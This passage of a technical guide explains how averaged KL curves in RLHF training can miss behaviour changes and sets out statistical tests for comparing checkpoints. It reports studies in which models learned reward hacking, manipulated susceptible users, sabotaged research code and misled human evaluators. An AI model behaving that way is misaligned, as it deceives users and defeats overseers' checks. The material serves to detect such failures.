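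No one could see this on an ordinary KL plot. With 64 prompts per batch, about 94 per cent of batches contain no such prompt. When a batch does contain one, it raises the batch's average KL by 0.16 nats, well below the batch-to-batch noise of about 0.45 nats estimated from Amini and colleagues' figures. To measure the long-run shift of 0.01 nats with a standard error of 0.005 nats, an engineer would have to average about 8,000 batches, more than many runs have.

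The KL penalty applies in full to each response, however rare its prompt. With TRL's default β, a response that adds 10 nats of KL loses 0.5 in reward. The policy will still adopt the behaviour on rare prompts if it raises the score by more than 0.5, but it has fewer opportunities to learn it there.

Reinforcement learning can still change a model's behaviour towards only a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The study used KTO, which learns from approval and disapproval of single responses, rather than PPO. The finding is about behaviour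 and doesn't show what a KL curve would have looked like. If the change had added 10 nats of KL with the susceptible users and none with the others, the average would have risen by 0.2 nats.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) directly measured differences in KL divergence between kinds of prompt in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*. For each set of prompts, they estimated the KL divergence of each of three publicly released 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models from the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

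| Prompts | DeepScaleR (GRPO) | R1-Distill (distillation) | s1.1 (supervised fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about recent events | 8.5 | 12.3 | 294 |
| Ethical judgements | 19.3 | 26.6 | 410 |
| Ethical judgements, with a jailbreak | 22.6 | 31.8 | 430 |
| Text openings likely to elicit toxic language | 346 | 357 | 474 |

The same GRPO model's KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model is 40 times as large on the toxicity prompts as on the questions about recent events. If a trainer logged KL on the questions alone, the curve would show about 8 nats and would not reflect the larger divergence on the toxicity prompts. Mixing in one toxicity prompt per 100 would raise the average to 11.8 nats, and one per 1,000 would raise it only to 8.8.

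Kini and colleagues also found that average toxicity on these prompts was 31.4 per cent for the GRPO-trained models, compared with 17.7 per cent for the instruction-tuned ones. Behaviour also changed where KL was low. On questions about events after the models' training data ended, where declining to answer is the sensible response, the GRPO models declined 16.7 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned models 24.5 per cent.

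Kini and colleagues measured these KLs on finished models, not during training, and they call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal. The figures also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR's developers started from the distilled model in the next column, not from the instruction-tuned one, so most of DeepScaleR's distance was probably there before GRPO began. Response length may also account for some of the gap between kinds of prompt, because many small differences add up over long reasoning. Still, the comparison shows that a single KL figure depends strongly on which prompts are averaged.

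### Prompts and contexts that training leaves out

If a kind of prompt never occurs in training, its share $D(x)$ is zero, so the policy's behaviour on it can't affect the curve, and the KL penalty doesn't restrain it. The policy can still change on such prompts, because every update adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other text. Jin and colleagues' maths-trained model, which stopped following some instructions, is a mild example.

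Anthropic published a more serious example in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments the company used. The model learned to cheat and also began to do things the tasks hadn't asked for, such as cooperating with malicious actors and attempting to sabotage research code. After RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks.

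This second stage matters most for reading an RLHF dashboard. During training on chat prompts, a KL curve would average over those prompts only, so it could level off once the chat behaviour had settled without giving any evidence about agentic tasks. As in the manipulation study, the result is about behaviour rather than measured KL, so it shows what the curve could miss but doesn't show that a particular curve was flat.

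Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tracked KL while fine-tuning language models so that scores on a small set of test prompts would better predict the worst failures in deployment. In their motivating example, one prompt in a hundred million gets a chat model to comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. A change confined to such prompts would be hard to see in average KL, because at 10 nats each they would add only 0.0000001 nats.

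Their main language-model experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, which can reason before it replies. In its default format, its first token opens a block of reasoning with a probability of 0.999. The trainer measured KL on ordinary user prompts only at that token. The researchers scored risk with reasoning switched off, so that the first token began the reply. They later measured KL in that setting too, for their own method and for a baseline that only minimised the risk scores.

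| Training method | KL at the first generated token (nats) | KL at the first reply token, reasoning off (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Training for predictable failures | 0.0064 | 1.35 |
| Direct risk minimisation | 0.95 | 2.44 |

The new method changed the model about 150 times less than the baseline did by the first measurement, but only 1.8 times less by the second. The first token was nearly certain before training, so any model that still opened a block of reasoning had to stay close to the original at that position. With reasoning on, the models from the new method answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, while the baseline models answered between none and nine, so the larger change in the second measurement doesn't mean that the new method broke the model.

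The same choice of position hid a complete failure in another set of runs. Schwarzer and Niekum trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic. They penalised KL at the first generated token and kept only checkpoints where it was at most 0.7 nats.

| Model size (parameters) | KL at the first generated token (nats) | KL at the first reply token, reasoning off (nats) |
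|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.024 to 0.32 | 6.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.15 to 0.24 | 13.2 |
| 4 billion | 0.013 to 0.21 | 14.8 |
| 8 billion | 0.49 to 0.53 | 10.0 |

With reasoning off, all of these models began their replies to all 256 ordinary test prompts with a pair of asterisks, at a probability of almost 1. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 14.8 nats means the original model would have begun that way about once in 2.7 million replies. The researchers tried three of the models on 16 ordinary prompts and got no usable replies, mostly just more asterisks. They no longer count these runs as evidence for their method.

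The training loss here was a forecasting error, not a PPO objective. An ordinary PPO log wouldn't fail in quite this way, because it sums the KL over every token of the sampled response, including the start of the reply. But PPO samples its responses in one format. If the policy always reasons first during training and a product later switches reasoning off, the first token of the reply appears in a context that the log never covered.

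Moving the penalty didn't solve the problem by itself. In later runs on toxic prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum applied it at the first reply token, with a tenth of the weight. When they also added two constraints that kept the risk scores close to their original values, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. Without those constraints, KL on ordinary prompts reached about 7 nats at the first reply token and 22 nats at the first generated token, which the penalty no longer covered. They checked the replies from only one of these unconstrained runs. In that run, the model had stopped opening a block of reasoning, and 9 of its 16 replies were degenerate.

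## How to test whether behaviour has changed

Engineers need a separate test for each of three questions: whether the policy has stopped changing, whether a particular behaviour has stayed the same, and whether the model is fit for use. Unlike the training curves, these tests all use saved checkpoints and a fixed set of prompts.

### Has the policy stopped changing?

Two checkpoints can have the same KL divergence from the reference model and still differ, so the test has to compare them with each other. The engineer takes one checkpoint from the start of the plateau and one from the end, and estimates the KL divergence of the later from the earlier on responses sampled from the later one. Both checkpoints need the same temperature, prompt format and length limit, and the same program should compute all the probabilities. Comparing a checkpoint with itself checks the code, since the result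 should be zero. Repeating the test on responses sampled from the earlier checkpoint is also worthwhile, because that version of the test is more sensitive to behaviours that have disappeared.

The mean KL over prompts can hide a large change on a few of them. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 prompts have a KL of 0.05 nats and the other 20 have a KL of 10 nats. The mean is about 0.25 nats, which looks small, but the 99th percentile is 10. Splitting the results by prompt group then shows where the change is. Useful groups include training prompts, new prompts of the same kind, and kinds of prompt that training left out, such as agentic tasks or a format with reasoning switched off.

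Estimating the upper percentiles of per-prompt KL requires several responses per prompt. For small changes, the variance of the log ratio between two policies is about twice their KL. If every prompt had a KL of 0.05 nats, estimates from single responses would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 nats and a 99th percentile of about 0.8 nats, even though no prompt was unusual. With 16 responses per prompt, the 99th percentile would be about 0.23 nats. The engineer can also use one set of samples to find the prompts with the highest estimates, then measure those prompts again with a fresh set.

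The test generates 16 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which is as much text as 250 PPO batches of 64 responses, so a smaller version is more practical for routine use. It covers only the chosen prompts, and it measures how far the policy moved but not what changed. The KL can also be low when rare behaviours have changed, because they can add very little to it.

### Has a particular behaviour changed?

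If the engineer can name the behaviour, they can test for a change directly by counting how often the behaviour occurs in samples from both checkpoints. The number of samples needed depends mostly on how rare it is.

Finding no cases of a behaviour in a small sample is weak evidence that the behaviour is rare. If its true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the rate, which is roughly $3/n$ for large $n$. The bound is about 1 per cent after 300 samples with no cases, but about 26 per cent after only 10.

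Comparing two checkpoints takes more samples. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the behaviour's rates in the two. To detect the difference with 80 per cent probability, using a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, each checkpoint needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

| Rate in one checkpoint | Rate in the other | Samples per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
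| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10,600 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,050 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |

In the second row, the engineer would expect about one case from one checkpoint and ten or eleven from the other. The formula slightly overstates the chance of detecting a difference when counts are this small. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, would detect the difference about 78 per cent of the time.

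The formula assumes independent samples, but several responses to one prompt are not independent. If an engineer draws ten responses to each of 100 prompts, and responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 responses estimate the rate about as precisely as 180 independent ones. It is therefore better to use more prompts with fewer responses each. Using more prompts also makes the test more likely to catch a behaviour that only certain prompts trigger. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers it, a test with 300 prompts has a 74 per cent chance of missing it.

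Someone also has to decide which responses show the behaviour. A language model can label thousands cheaply, but its mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. If the model wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of ordinary responses, a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent looks like a rise from 0.6 to 1.5 per cent, and detecting it takes about 2,000 samples per checkpoint instead of 1,050. The model would then flag about 40 responses across the two checkpoints, few enough for a person to read.

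A test that finds no significant difference does not show that the rates are equal. If the behaviour appears in 10 per cent of 1,000 responses from each checkpoint, the true rates could still differ by up to 2.6 percentage points in either direction. The engineer should report that interval, because a difference of that size matters for some behaviours and not for others.

### Is the behaviour acceptable?

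Human approval is the obvious standard outside the reward loop, but people can make the same mistakes as a reward model trained on human judgments.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared human approval with known correct answers. They used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. For the questions, they tried a general reward model, trained on public comparisons of chatbots, and a task-specific one, trained on people's judgements of such arguments. For the programs, they replaced the reward model with a check that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest unit tests. This check imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

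The team then drew 250 questions per task and had people judge the models' answers from before and after PPO, without telling them which model wrote each answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. To establish which answers were correct, the team used three to five readers with no time limit for the reading task and an average of 34 unit tests per program.

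| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 to 48.2 | 46.7 to 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 to 58.5 | 41.0 to 65.1 |
| Programs, two unit tests | +14.3 | 31.3 to 45.7 | 29.6 to 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness hardly improved. Careless evaluation is unlikely to explain this, because the evaluators earned more for correct judgements and spent slightly longer on the later model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Some wrong programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote. One passed four of those tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

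As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and approval rose only slightly or fell. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than PPO alone, made wrong outputs more convincing.

Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind them and found that the reward models never received the passages the questions were about, so they could not check answers against them. The policy received only the opening of each passage. GPT-4o compared these shortened passages with the originals and judged that 86 to 88 per cent lacked the information needed to answer. A policy trained without that information has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still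 learn to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They supplied the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original setup.

When Chandna and colleagues put the missing-passage problems back but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the score rose, which it had done in the original setup. The missing text explains why the policy failed to improve, but this experiment doesn't show that it alone caused the reward hacking. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test how much this mattered. The original team replied that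 they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check long texts either.

The human study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but stronger evidence that tests of behaviour need independent answers. Whatever the cause, approval rose more than correctness did, and this could be detected only by checking against the independent answers.

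Counting the letters in 50 responses would have revealed another problem. In the replication of the original setup, each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 per cent of its answers. The starting model had already answered B 88.5 per cent of the time, which the original team did not know.

Some tasks, such as summarisation, have no answer key. The nearest substitute is a smaller number of careful judgements by experts who have the source text and enough time, and who don't know which checkpoint wrote each output. Distinguishing a 55 per cent win rate from an even split with 80 per cent power takes about 785 comparisons. Most of the cost is people's time, and the study by Wen and colleagues took 150 hours. Using a language model as the judge costs much less, but it may share the reward model's biases, such as a bias towards long answers.

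### Finding changes that nobody named in advance

Counting works only for behaviours that someone has thought of. The easiest way to look for others is to sort the responses sampled for the checkpoint comparison by their log ratio and read those at the top, whose probability has risen most since the earlier checkpoint. A behaviour that rose from one in a million to 1 per cent adds about 9.2 nats to a response's log ratio. If the checkpoints are otherwise 0.5 nats apart, log ratios have a standard deviation of about 1, so the response stands out clearly. At 10 nats apart, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and the response could be hard to distinguish from others with many small changes in wording. The method also requires the behaviour to occur at least once in the sample.

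*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automatic detector. The paper's reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a list of numbers, called its latent representation, and computes the score from those numbers. Training rewards the model for keeping information that predicts which response people prefer and penalises it for keeping anything else.

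To use InfoRM as a detector, an engineer collects responses from the fine-tuned model that existed before PPO, and computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of their latent representations. For each new response with representation $s$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$d^2 = (s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)$$

The Mahalanobis distance $d$ measures how far a response's representation lies from the old ones, giving more weight to deviations in directions where the old ones varied little. If the old representations follow a normal distribution, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least that large. The detector flags responses for which that probability is below 1 per cent. The share of flagged responses, called the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), should be about 1 per cent if nothing has changed.

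Miao and colleagues tested MOP in PPO runs with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In runs that used a standard reward model for training, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Late in those runs, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy over the fine-tuned model less often. The responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were far from the fine-tuned model's responses. These runs used InfoRM only for measurement, so an engineer could use it as a monitor without changing the reward, but would have to train it as a second reward model.

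In the latent space of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking, so an engineer can't use the detector with just any reward model. Simpler measures, Euclidean and cosine distance, did not clearly separate hacked responses even in InfoRM's latent space. Using InfoRM to supply the reward did not eliminate hacking either. Late in training, the policies got somewhat worse on prompts that invite harmful answers. On one set of these prompts, the Qwen model trained with InfoRM and no KL penalty won 29.7 per cent of comparisons and lost 37.8 per cent against a model trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty.

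There is also little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of hacking, because Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 look for known patterns, namely excessive caution, answers that miss the question, and long or repetitive text. InfoRM might not flag the wrong arguments that convinced Wen and colleagues' evaluators. It also discards information that did not predict preferences, so it may not register a change that annotators never noticed, such as a security flaw in working code. A genuine improvement can also show up as an outlier.

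The detector may flag more than 1 per cent of unchanged responses, because Miao and colleagues removed the most extreme old responses before fitting the normal distribution. The engineer can measure the true baseline by running the detector on old responses held back from the fit. To study a plateau, the engineer can fit the distribution to responses from the earlier checkpoint instead of the fine-tuned model.

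Sparse autoencoders offer another way to compare two sets of responses. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, which people can often interpret. The engineer passes responses from both checkpoints through the same language model and compares how often each feature is active. For example, a feature for apologies might be active in 4 per cent of the earlier responses and 11 per cent of the later ones.

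Testing 20,000 autoencoder features at the 1 per cent level gives about 200 false alarms by chance when nothing has changed. Repeating the test for those 200 on fresh responses leaves about two. The method needs a suitable autoencoder, which is expensive to train if none exists, and it can't detect a change for which the autoencoder has no feature.

The engineer can also compare features inside the two checkpoints, which might show changes that don't yet appear in the text. A related experiment gives reason for caution. Wen and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to spot incorrect programs from a PPO-trained model. It did little better than guessing, although a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

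The engineer can also give a language model a batch of responses from each checkpoint and ask it for possible differences, such as "responses in the second batch more often end with an offer of further help". A separate model, or a person, then checks each suggestion on fresh responses with the checkpoint labels hidden. This check is essential because a language model will usually suggest differences even between two batches from the same checkpoint.

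This method takes little effort and produces descriptions that anyone can understand, but it tends to miss rare changes. A behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of responses will be absent from a batch of 20 responses 82 per cent of the time, and from a batch of 200 13 per cent of the time. The reader may also overlook errors that take expertise to notice, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did.

### Reading an invented training log

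The following log is from an invented PPO run with a frozen reward model, a frozen reference model and a β of 0.05. Each row averages 200 batches of 64 responses, and KL is the total per response.

| Step | Total loss | Token entropy (nats) | Reference KL (nats) | Score | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.80 | 12.1 | 3.10 | 180 |
| 3,000 | 0.011 | 0.79 | 12.0 | 3.28 | 196 |
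| 4,000 | 0.010 | 0.80 | 12.1 | 3.45 | 214 |

The average score rose by 0.35 while the loss, entropy and KL stayed level, so the level curves don't show that the run has converged. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, each row's average is accurate to about 0.01, and the rise is too large to be noise. A frozen reward model always gives the same response to the same prompt the same score, so either the policy now writes different responses, or the prompts or sampling settings have changed.

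The KL penalty is 0.05 × 12.1, or about 0.6, in both the first and the last row, so the penalised reward rose by the same 0.35. The policy had therefore not reached its optimum at step 2,000.

The interpretation of the entropy and KL columns depends on response length. Multiplying token entropy by length gives the entropy of whole responses, which rose from about 144 to 171 nats. Dividing KL by length gives KL per token, which fell from 0.067 to 0.057 nats. This may be because the added text is easy for the reference model to predict, as stock phrases would be, or because the policy has moved closer to the reference model in other respects.

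In TRL, a falling `val/num_eos_tokens` would suggest that more responses are reaching the length limit before they finish. Hugging Face recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of such responses. The gradient norm is also worth plotting. Ackermann and colleagues saw it increase as true performance collapsed in a run where a language model judged answers to maths problems. They used a relative of GRPO, so a similar increase in PPO would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that performance had collapsed.

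The log leaves at least five explanations open.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Later batches had different prompts | Run both checkpoints on the same 500 prompts | Score and length hardly differ |
| Longer answers are more useful | Experts compare answers without a time limit | They prefer the later answers and find more correct content |
| The policy adds padding to please the reward model | Experts mark what each answer adds | The extra text adds nothing useful |
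| A few responses exploit the reward model | Compare the full distributions of scores, and read the responses with the highest log ratios | A small share of responses accounts for most of the rise |
| Wrong answers have become more convincing | Check claims against known answers | Approval rises but correctness doesn't |

The first step should be to run both checkpoints on the same prompts, because all the other tests can reuse the responses. The change in response length in the training log gives a rough idea of the KL to expect between the checkpoints. If response lengths are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 60 tokens, an increase of 34 tokens in the mean requires a KL of at least 0.16 nats. A much lower KL on the fixed prompts would suggest that the training prompts had changed.

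If the policy has changed, the next step is to check how the rise in score is spread across responses. An average gain of 0.35 could mean that every response scores slightly higher, or that 5 per cent of responses score 7 points higher and the rest are unchanged. The logged mean is the same in both cases, but a histogram of scores would show the difference.

If the gain is spread evenly, the engineer could check how score and length are related at step 2,000 among responses to the same prompt. If responses that are 34 tokens longer typically score 0.34 points higher, length could account for nearly the whole rise. The longer answers may still deserve their higher scores, and only judges who know the subject, or an answer key, can show whether the extra length is useful detail or padding.

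A bug may also distort the updates while the log looks normal. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes an error in TRL's GRPO code, where one of the corrections replaced each token's probability ratio with an average over the response. The loss fell normally although the gradients were wrong, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have revealed it. But an engineer can catch this kind of error by calculating the ratios and loss by hand for two or three short responses and comparing them with the trainer's values.
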